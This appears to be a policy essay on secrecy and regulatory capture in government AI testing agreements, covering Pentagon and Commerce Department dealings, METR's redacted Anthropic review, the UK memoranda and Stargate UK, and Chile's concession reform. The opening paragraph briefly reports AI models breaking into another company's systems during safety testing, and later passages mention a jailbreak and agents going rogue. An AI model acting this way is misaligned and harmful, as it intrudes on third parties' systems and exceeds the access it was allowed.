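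Companies sometimes voluntarily disclose embarrassing incidents. In August 2026, Nolan reported that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to reveal that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. The secret federal framework has no process for publicly reporting such incidents before a model's release, according to Axios, so the public depended on the companies' willingness to disclose them. These disclosures may have been easier to make because another company had been breached and could have gone public itself. If so, they are weak evidence of whether developers would disclose incidents that stay internal.

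### How much of the secrecy is justified?

Some secrecy about these agreements is clearly justified. If the government published its tests for dangerous cyber skills, a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and a hostile state would learn what American officials worry about most. A full list of what a military model refuses to do would also help an enemy find the model's weak points. Developers have trade secrets, and a company that shows the government an unreleased product needs to know that its rivals won't hear about it.

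Keeping drafts private also has benefits. If P00003 was a draft, OpenAI had to answer publicly for a clause it says it rejected. A company that expects this may propose fewer safety terms in writing, and officials may prefer to settle matters by phone.

But these reasons apply only to particular kinds of information, while the government has often withheld whole documents. An enemy would learn very little about how the military fights abroad from the wording of a ban on domestic surveillance. OpenAI published a description of its red lines, so it evidently didn't think revealing their existence was dangerous. The government doesn't claim commercial confidentiality for the framework itself, which it had already discussed with competing companies.

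Not everyone who has run such a programme thinks safety testing must be secret. Jack Shanahan, the first chief of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he always made clear he wouldn't discuss anything sensitive, but felt he owed it to people to talk about testing. He thought a defence official questioned about the four 2025 awards should have said more plainly that the Pentagon would work with the companies to understand how they test their models.

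The security argument for secrecy is weakest for Congress, which routinely handles classified information and can read a contract in a secure room without revealing it to an enemy. Senator Warren asked for unclassified answers as far as practicable, so the Pentagon could send the rest through classified channels.

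## Can the bodies that check AI developers be captured?

When the public can't read an agreement or a test result, it has to trust the officials and outside evaluators who can. Many of them depend on the developers for models, data and expertise. This dependence could lead to capture, where they serve the developers instead of the public.

### How firms capture regulators

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One reason is that a firm has far more at stake than any single member of the public. Suppose a testing rule costs each of four developers $25 million a year and prevents $1 of harm to each of 300 million people. The rule's $300 million benefit exceeds its $100 million cost, but each developer can afford to hire lobbyists to fight it, while almost nobody will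 write to Congress to defend a benefit of $1.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, model a regulator that knows things about the firm that the legislature doesn't. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The regulator sometimes finds evidence that the firm's costs are low. It can hide the evidence but can't fake it.
2. If the regulator hides it, the legislature overpays the firm by an amount G.
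3. The firm can therefore offer the regulator favours. Each dollar's worth of favours costs the firm k dollars, where k is more than 1, because a quiet promise of a job is clumsier than cash.
4. The regulator reports the evidence if the reward R for doing so is large enough:

R ≥ G / k

If an official's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and favours cost the firm five times what they are worth to the official, the reward for a thorough report has to be at least $2 million to match what the firm could offer. Few civil servants receive rewards that large. The legislature can also make silence less valuable to the firm, for instance by paying the firm closer to its actual costs.

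The model depends on the regulator being able to keep a finding quiet, which is easier when test results are confidential.

Capture can also happen through staff who move between regulators and firms. An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions. But former developer employees also know where to look for problems, so a testing body that hired none of them would probably be worse at its job.

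### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture too easily. If neighbours hear a father and son arguing days before someone murders the father, the police have a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him. To show capture, they want an argument to provide three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it is wrong.
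2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

By this standard, showing that an industry benefits from a rule doesn't prove capture. Once large firms had complied with US limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the cost of complying was keeping new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because they are hard to change or the public likes them.

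Even a written plan to influence a regulator doesn't prove that the regulator was captured. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new railroad commission, predicting that it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what Olney expected the commission to do.

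Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the regulation less useful, but the regulation still does more good than harm. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. If so, evidence that a developer had influenced a testing body would usually be a reason to fix the body rather than close it.

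The first step, defining the public interest, is unusually hard for AI. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes as the measure, so that capture means industry has pushed an agency away from what the law intended. But the US government oversees frontier models mostly through executive orders and voluntary agreements, so there is little statutory intent to measure against. A reasonable substitute is that evaluators should test models competently, report dangers to people who can act on them, and publish what they safely can. This definition is open to dispute, as the standard requires.

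It's also unclear how much influence amounts to capture. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that nobody has settled whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection would be enough.

### Testing agreements and the freedom to leave them

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets models before release because developers agree to provide them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), officials weren't blocking releases under the agreements that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May, but their reviews could affect how and when a model came out.

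Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer could stop taking part. CAISI would then probably have to wait for the public release and test the model with its safeguards on. It would learn about dangers later and have a harder time finding them. The developer would lose the government's feedback and some goodwill, but it could still sell the model.

An evaluator that depends on a company for access to its models has a reason to be agreeable. Suppose an official is deciding whether to call a flaw "serious" or "an area for improvement", and knows that the company will soon decide whether to submit its next model. The official may choose the milder phrase even if the company offers no job and makes no threat. This is close to Laffont and Tirole's model, with continued access as the favour.

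Capture through this route is plausible, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it has happened. Someone would have to find a softened result and trace it to a developer. The known changes at CAISI point instead to influence from the administration, which had the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated to suit its priorities and told the centre to pause its public reports.

The balance also changed in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. A developer that leaves CAISI's programme now has to consider what else the same department might do. That makes withdrawal less likely but also makes the agreements less voluntary.

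### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR is an independent research group that evaluates frontier models. It isn't a public body, so it can't be captured in the strict sense. But governments and the public rely on its findings, and it needs developers' permission to see most of what it studies.

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment and received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

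Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The redactions matter because the findings depend heavily on how METR analysed the data. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. To judge which figure to believe, outsiders need the evidence that Anthropic removed.

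So a developer controlled much of what the public could learn from an outside review, but it is less clear that this went against the public interest. If faster AI progress is dangerous, keeping research methods from rivals could protect the public as well as Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic would make the same redactions for either reason.

There is little support for the further claim that METR's judgement has been captured. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the small sample and framing of the company's staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's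 own early warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could easily have avoided both unfavourable findings.

METR also negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no important redactions except where it noted them. Developers haven't necessarily become more secretive since then, because the spring report was about AI agents going rogue inside the companies, and the speed of a company's research is probably a more sensitive commercial subject.

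### Forecasts, comments, lobbying and jobs

Under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers, the companies forecast the risks of their own models, according to The Intercept. The stated reasons are the developers' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and the need to avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees a conflict of interest. She says developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race.

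A developer's forecast of a hostile country's AI capabilities could influence policy without containing anything false. Suppose the developer spends most of a briefing on what that country's models might do in two years, and only two minutes on how often its own model mistakes a school for a warehouse. The Pentagon might then buy more AI and test it less.

The conflict of interest is written into the contracts. Capture is plausible but unproven, because the forecasts aren't public and nobody has traced a decision to a forecast. All four agreements use the same wording, which suggests that the Pentagon drafted it and wanted the advice. If officials asked for the arrangement, it is less likely that the industry engineered it.

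Formal comments on proposed rules are much easier to study. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government requests for views on AI to test whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

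That is useful evidence about one channel, but it doesn't cover what companies tell officials in private. A developer with direct access to the person writing a rule has less need to cite evidence in a written submission. The study also doesn't measure how agencies used the evidence they received. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on federal rules generally, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text.

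People most often cite lobbying budgets and job moves as evidence of capture, but neither can show it alone. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the US telecommunications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and later left for a senior job at Comcast, which the agency regulated. They call capture plausible in cases like this but stress that plausibility is far from proof. The commissioner may, for instance, have believed in the decisions. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence that an official softened a test result at a developer's request and later joined the company, and a list of job changes would show only the move.

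Lobbying totals have the same weakness. A company might spend $10 million opposing a rule and lose, or get what it wants with one conversation. Large totals do show that developers are trying to influence policy, which helps meet the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard but not the second.

### When the state acts against its own suppliers

In the summer of 2026, the US government abruptly hurt AI developers, which it would be expected to be reluctant to do if they had captured it. The table draws on the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and on Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

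| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces that its Mythos model has powerful hacking abilities |
| 2 June | Trump's executive order sets up a voluntary framework for new models and disclaims any mandatory licensing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
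| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to Axios |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the framework but doesn't publish it |

The Brennan Center (2026) describes a government order that banned foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

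The legal basis was weak. According to the Harvard Law Review blog, the government could have tried to add the models themselves to the list of controlled exports. But the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. According to Just Security, the executive order cited no statute that would allow mandatory licensing, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to impose it without one.

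The forced withdrawal is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of capture, in which developers get whatever they want. It doesn't rule out capture by a competitor, since Stigler's theory also covers firms that use regulation against their rivals, but the evidence here doesn't support the idea that a rival was behind the withdrawal. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. But Amazon's cloud customers use Claude, so Amazon had something to lose. OpenAI, the most obvious beneficiary, had to restrict its own launch two weeks later.

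A better-supported criticism is that officials acted without published criteria. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary and says it's hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could misuse the same power, for example by having officials secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, warns that a government power to block releases will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. Neither think tank shows that such misuse has happened.

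The new power could also make capture more likely later. If a month's delay would cost a developer $500 million, an official's decision to approve the launch today is worth that much to the company, which is a very large G in Laffont and Tirole's model. Keeping the criteria secret increases the risk, because outsiders can't tell whether the official applied them.

### A government that owns shares in a developer

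Some governments may also become part-owners of AI companies. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and that India might take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support. The US has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Government stakes are attractive because they would let citizens share in the profits from AI, perhaps through a public fund.

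A state that owns shares in a developer it regulates has a conflict of interest. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and the state owns 5%. A safety rule that cut the company's value by 4% would cost shareholders $40 billion, including $2 billion for the state. The rule might still be well worth it, but the public accounts would show the $2 billion loss and not the accidents the rule prevented.

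Kalash thinks a small public stake could give developers "political insurance", because a state that owns part of a company may be less willing to investigate it. This is a plausible motive for a company to offer shares, but there is no evidence that it was OpenAI's. The stake was still under discussion in July. There is therefore no evidence yet of capture through public shareholdings, although a state that bought shares would almost automatically have a conflict of interest.

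Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power, away from the ministries that buy or regulate AI. That would help, but a finance minister would still know what the shares were worth. State ownership doesn't guarantee closer supervision. Italy still owned its motorway operator in 1993, when the problem with the Genoa bridge's cables was reportedly already known.

### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

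Another criticism is that safety rules are themselves a form of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers may expose the public to regulatory capture by hurrying to protect it from AI, because they know little about the technology and seek advice from the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

Large companies can also bear the costs more easily. If every developer has to spend $5 million a year on audits, a company with sales of $50 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with sales of $10 million spends half. The large company might support the rule for that reason alone.

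*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that developers aren't the only ones who might capture a central AI regulator. Teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies could all lose work to AI, and they might push the regulator to restrict it. Capture by these groups would make the rules too strict. It would still fit Carpenter and Moss's definition, which allows for capture by other interest groups.

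How much a rule burdens small developers depends on how it is written. A rule can exempt them, for example by applying only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Tech Policy Press notes that a company can arrange its training to stay below such a threshold or improve a model cheaply afterwards. The exemption still spares most start-ups. The unpublished US framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so its direct burden falls on the largest developers rather than their smaller rivals.

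The other reply is that a rule can help large firms and still be worth having. Requiring airlines to maintain their planes makes it more expensive to start an airline, but it also protects passengers. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that developers had pushed the rule away from the public interest, not just that they could afford to comply with it.

Leaving developers unregulated doesn't remove their influence. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A badly designed safety rule could plausibly protect incumbents, but the general claim that safety rules exist for that purpose is unsupported.

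### Captured or conflicted?

The US government buys AI models, tests them, promotes the industry and controls exports. It may also become a shareholder. These roles give it conflicting aims, but that does not necessarily mean it has been captured and is serving someone else's interests.

A captured body departs from the public interest because the industry has steered it, while a conflicted body may do so for reasons of its own. The Pentagon pressed for a model with fewer limits, over Anthropic's resistance. Administration officials wanted the testing framework kept secret, and even the developers had to rely on memory for what it contained. In both cases the government pursued its own aims, sometimes at its suppliers' expense, so "conflicted" fits better than "captured".

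A ban on officials taking jobs at developers might reduce capture, but it wouldn't stop a defence secretary who sincerely wants a model without restrictions. When the state and a developer want the same thing, outsiders may not be able to tell whose idea it was.

The difference between capture and a conflict of interest would be easier to see if CAISI found a serious flaw in a model that the Pentagon urgently wanted. If the developer had captured CAISI, the centre would play down the flaw at the developer's request. If CAISI only had a conflict of interest, it might play down the flaw even when the developer wanted to delay the launch and fix it.

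## Is the risk greater for a country with no frontier developer of its own?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could threaten the company's other business because it was both a customer and part of the company's home government. Other governments can't easily do that to an American developer. They can refuse to buy a model or ban it within their own borders, but the US government can usually do the developer more harm.

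Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in a mid-sized country and $30 billion elsewhere. That country's government can threaten at most the $1 billion. The US government can stop exports, delay launches and shut the company out of federal work, so it can threaten most of the total. If the two governments make opposite demands, the developer will almost certainly obey the US. The mid-sized country then has to negotiate with the US too, even though the US never signed the agreement.

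This weakness has one safety advantage. A government that can't coerce a developer will struggle to make it drop a safety condition, as the Pentagon tried to do. But the government will also struggle to make the developer accept one.

Britain is a useful case because it has published memoranda with three developers. It isn't entirely without a frontier developer of its own, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, signed the DeepMind memorandum.

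### What Britain's three memoranda promise

The table compares three memoranda that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed in 2025: the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), and the OpenAI memorandum that the government published in July. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

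| | Anthropic, February | OpenAI, July | Google DeepMind, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date | No end date | 36 months |
| Public services | Explore better online access to government services | Identify uses across government, possibly including justice and defence | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and a Gemini based on England's curriculum |
| Science and infrastructure | Explore scientific uses and the AI supply chain | Possibly take part in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Priority access for UK scientists to its research tools |
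| Safety testing | Continue joint research with AISI | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | Priority access for AISI to frontier models |
| Duty to tell the public about incidents or model changes | None | None | None |

None of this is legally binding. Any of the companies could stop at any time without breaching a contract, although doing so would probably annoy a government it wants as a customer.

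Google DeepMind's promise to give AISI priority access is the most useful one for safety, because it covers the models themselves. But the two sides didn't define "priority", so Google DeepMind could keep the promise by handing over a new model two months before release or the day before.

The British public can at least read all three memoranda in full, which Americans can't do with the Pentagon's contracts. The Google DeepMind memorandum also rules out any advantage for the company in future government purchases. That rule is sensible, but officials who have spent three years exploring Gemini will know it much better than they know its rivals.

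### Stargate UK

The most concrete project to follow the memoranda was Stargate UK, part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced the project on 16 September 2025, with the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale as partners. OpenAI's models would run on computers in Britain for uses where location matters, such as critical public services, finance and national security.

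OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, in the first quarter of 2026, and possibly 31,000 over time. "Offtake" here means using capacity that somebody else builds. The UK government used firmer wording in its press release, which said OpenAI would "take up to 8,000 GPUs". But OpenAI had said only that it would explore the option, and even the government's wording set no minimum.

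OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no date for resuming and that its regulatory complaint was about copyright.

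The pause could look like bargaining over Britain's copyright rules. It isn't hold-up in the strict sense, because OpenAI was withholding its own investment, not exploiting one that Britain had already made. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, according to Bloomberg, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. OpenAI might well have paused even if Britain had offered cheap electricity and the copyright law it wanted.

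The preparation also seems to have been limited. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently hadn't visited a key site before the announcement.

The published terms committed OpenAI to so little that it didn't have to renegotiate anything, even though the government had presented the project as part of a national plan.

### Software arrived before the data centres

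The memoranda's software projects have gone better. Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. According to the UK government, OpenAI's GPT-4o was already sorting public responses to consultations when the company signed its memorandum. *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal* (Claridge, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind also planned to open its first automated research lab in Britain in 2026.

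Google had separately committed £5 billion to UK infrastructure, research and government IT earlier in 2025, before the memorandum, according to Fortune (2025). The memorandum itself involves no money.

Some of the larger investment figures were never commitments. The government said its AI Growth Zone in the North East, where Stargate UK was to have a site, could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that this figure was DSIT's estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres in the region had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone. EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report and so isn't a neutral source, but the description of the £20 billion is in DSIT's own words.

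A project outside the memoranda has had similar trouble. Microsoft had agreed to lease capacity at a data centre that Nscale planned in Loughton, near London, but confirmed in October 2026 that it had pulled out, according to *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Nscale still intends to build the centre, but that grid power won't arrive until the 2030s.

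So far, Britain seems to have expanded its use of foreign models more than its own computing capacity to run them. This is unsurprising, since a department can start using a chatbot within weeks, while a data centre needs land, chips and a grid connection.

### Models, computing sites and the supplier's home government

A country can depend on foreign AI in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

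| Dependence on | What could go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's models | The developer raises prices, changes the model or withdraws it | Other developers to switch to |
| Computing sites the developer controls | The site can run only that developer's models, or runs others badly | Sites that the state or a neutral company controls |
| The supplier's home government | It bans exports or tells the developer to withhold a model | Models that the home government can't recall |

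For ordinary office work, a British department's dependence on a developer's models is probably no worse than an American agency's. US agencies' experience suggests that the department could switch models if it hadn't built too much around one.

Computing sites can create stronger dependence. Leicht explains in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that a developer can write a contract that allows only its own models on the site. It can also supply chips designed for those models, so that the buyer may legally run a rival's model but it performs worse. Google, which makes its own chips, is best placed to do this.

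A foreign customer is clearly in a worse position because it also depends on the supplier's home government. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models began with a Commerce Department letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export the Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The British government asked for an exemption, and Washington's answer was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic didn't help, because the US government, rather than the company, was refusing access.

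A data centre in Britain wouldn't necessarily have helped either. The letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so Anthropic would presumably have needed one licence to put the models on British computers and another to pass them to a new user there. A local data centre can keep sensitive data in the country, but it doesn't give the country a right to the model.

A British parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could cut off key technologies, and it linked this risk to research, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The priority access that Google DeepMind has promised British scientists carries the same risk, because the promise comes from an American company.

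The June episode lasted less than three weeks and covered only two new models, so it shouldn't be exaggerated. The US government also has a reason to be a reliable supplier, because customers will look elsewhere if it cuts them off too often. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, the two governments agreed to promote exports of chips, data centres and models.

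Safety testing also depends on the US government. *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that the US has asked labs to hold back new models from AISI. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic hadn't offered AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) says officials suspect AISI's access now depends on the US government as well as the companies. Anthropic broke no promise, because its memorandum mentions joint research but not access to models.

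The exclusion evidently wasn't permanent, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes results from a pre-release version of the later Mythos 5.2. But if the suspicion is right, a foreign government can lose early access to a model even when the developer isn't trying to hide anything. A binding contract with the developer would help only if the home government allowed the developer to honour it.

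### Can a small buyer turn this to its advantage?

The contrary view is that a small country can do rather well because several developers want its business. The UK signed with three of them in ten months without promising any of them exclusivity. When OpenAI signed, Engadget pointed out that Britain could still accept a rival offer from Anthropic. Leicht adds that developers fear their products are becoming interchangeable, so they value lasting deals with governments. A country that knows what it wants could use this to ask for more.

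This seems right about price and service, and may be right about safety conditions too, since a government could give its business to whichever developer offers the earliest testing access. But the government would have to make that a requirement, and the UK's memoranda contain nothing similar.

But competition among these developers doesn't protect a country from the US government, because all three are American or American-owned. Countries also compete for data centres. *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026) reports that George Osborne, Britain's former chancellor, promoted Canada as a site five months after OpenAI paused its British project. If Britain demanded incident reports as a condition of a grid connection, OpenAI could build in Canada instead.

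Once built, a data centre should give the host state more leverage, as a mine does in the obsolescing bargain. The host can then raise taxes on the data centre or demand new disclosures. Leicht argues nearly the opposite, that a country that buys a data centre is "largely stuck with it".

A country with no frontier developer of its own may or may not face greater risk, depending on who paid for the infrastructure. Suppose a data centre costs £2 billion. If the developer owns it, the developer loses most by leaving, and the host state can press for better terms. If the state owns it and the chips suit only one developer's models, the state loses most when that developer leaves. If a third company builds it and the developer only rents capacity, the third company bears most of the loss.

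Stargate UK and Loughton both followed the rental model. OpenAI and Microsoft could withdraw from sites that Nscale had planned, so Britain had very little leverage over either company. A host government that wants leverage should therefore care more about how much of its own money the developer has invested in a data centre than about whether the data centre is on its soil.

Even then, the host's leverage is limited. It can seize the building and the chips, but it may not have a usable copy of the model, and the developer's home government might retaliate.

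### Four ways to depend less

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma for countries without frontier developers. They can adopt American or Chinese models and become dependent, or limit their use and fall behind. The main proposals for escaping this dilemma are pooled buying, a multinational developer, public models and open-weight models.

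**Pooled buying** is the easiest to arrange. Leicht suggests that a group of governments with clear requirements would be more attractive to developers than each would be alone. Leicht doesn't estimate the cost, which would mostly be officials' time. If ten countries each spend $50 million a year on AI, a developer that refuses their shared demand for incident reports risks losing $500 million a year instead of $50 million. The strongest objection is that the developer can't exempt them from its own government's export controls. Washington might be more receptive to ten governments than it was to Britain, but they would still have to ask for an exemption.

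**A multinational developer** is what Abecassis and colleagues recommend. Several mid-sized countries would pool their money, researchers and computing power to build frontier models that they governed together. The paper gives these projections for what the leading developers will spend:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
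| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

If ten countries split the 2028 costs equally, each would pay about $2.1 billion for the cluster and $660 million per training run, which rich countries could afford. The EU already plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. But that count includes researchers who moved to California years ago and may not want to return.

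The strongest objection is probably that governments would move too slowly. On these projections, the cost of a leading training run rises 13-fold in three years, and governments could easily take that long to decide where to put the cluster and who runs it. They would also start far behind. The paper estimates that in October 2025 the US had computing power equal to about 1.08 million Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000.

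The partnership wouldn't remove dependence on Washington either, as long as it used American chips. Abecassis and colleagues accept that it couldn't eliminate every dependency at once and would start with the models. The partnership could also create a new dependency, because the country hosting the cluster would have some power over the other members. Abecassis and colleagues rate the partnership above every alternative on capability and sovereignty, but they are comparing a proposal with existing options.

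**Public models**, which a single government would pay for and run as a public service, would avoid the need for an international agreement. A frontier model looks too expensive for most countries. A single leading training run in 2026 costs about six times as much as Britain's £137 million AI for Science Strategy, excluding the cost of the computing cluster. A smaller model would be much cheaper and might be good enough to sort consultation responses. The strongest objection is that officials would compare it with the best commercial model and want that instead, as some Pentagon staff did when they delayed giving up Claude, and the government would also be overseeing its own product.

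Open-weight models are the cheapest way to protect against a sudden cut-off, because a government can keep its own copy. Abecassis and colleagues say in one place that these models lag closed ones by more than six months, and in another that the lag is three months for certain capabilities. Either lag would be tolerable for many public services, though perhaps not for cyber defence. Some licences also restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications.

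The strongest objection is that a government may not be able to get later versions. The paper predicts that security agencies will press developers not to release open models once they become dangerous enough. A government's existing copy would then fall further behind each year. A country could still keep one as a backup and use commercial models from day to day. It would need to test the backup regularly so that staff know what mistakes it makes before an emergency.

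## Which rules make safety and transparency conditions harder to bargain away?

Backup models and pooled buying make it easier for a government to leave a supplier. A government can also make its agreements harder to change. The best before-and-after evidence on this comes from Chile.

### Chile's concession reform

Chile's public works ministry used to add work to a concession by agreement with the operator alone. According to IJGlobal's *Chile's PPP legal reform and its impacts*, the government often cited the example of an urban toll road in Santiago whose contract grew to include major sewer and subway works without any bidding.

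A Chilean law of January 2010 changed this. If a renegotiation adds works, the ministry now has to put them out to tender, and the existing operator and related companies can't bid. The law also set up an independent panel of two lawyers, two engineers and an economist. According to the International Bar Association's *The Covid-19 pandemic in the recommendations of the Chilean Technical Concessions Panel*, neither side can take a technical or economic dispute to arbitration until the panel has considered it. The panel hears both sides in public and makes a recommendation within 30 days. It also gives an opinion on whether larger renegotiations are fair.

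The recommendations aren't binding. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic report in *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure* that the parties accept them in about 40% of cases. The other cases go to arbitrators, who take the recommendation into account, so ignoring it is risky.

The paper compares how much the two sides renegotiated during construction, as a share of the initial investment:

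| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 26.1% (29 concessions) | 0.7% (15 concessions) |
| All transport | 27.6% (44 concessions) | 0.9% (25 concessions) |

On a $100 million transport project, that is a fall from about $28 million to less than $1 million. Construction was the right phase to check first, because deals made in that phase accounted for 78% of the money in earlier Chilean renegotiations. But a minister who can't add a junction while the road is being built might wait until it opens. The later projects may also have been simpler. In 2021 the Chilean academic Eduardo Bitran cited the fall in a newspaper column, *De nuevo renegociando las concesiones* ("Renegotiating concessions again"), whose title suggests the pressure to reopen contracts hadn't gone away.

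The tender rule probably did more than the panel, which issued its first recommendation only in 2015. The rule discourages both firm-led and government-led changes, because an operator that can't build the additional works has little to gain from proposing them, and the minister loses a quick way to build things outside the budget.

Outside review may matter most where officials take bribes. Engel and colleagues cite research finding that, on projects by the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht, renegotiations averaged 71% of the initial investment where the company paid bribes and 6% where it didn't.

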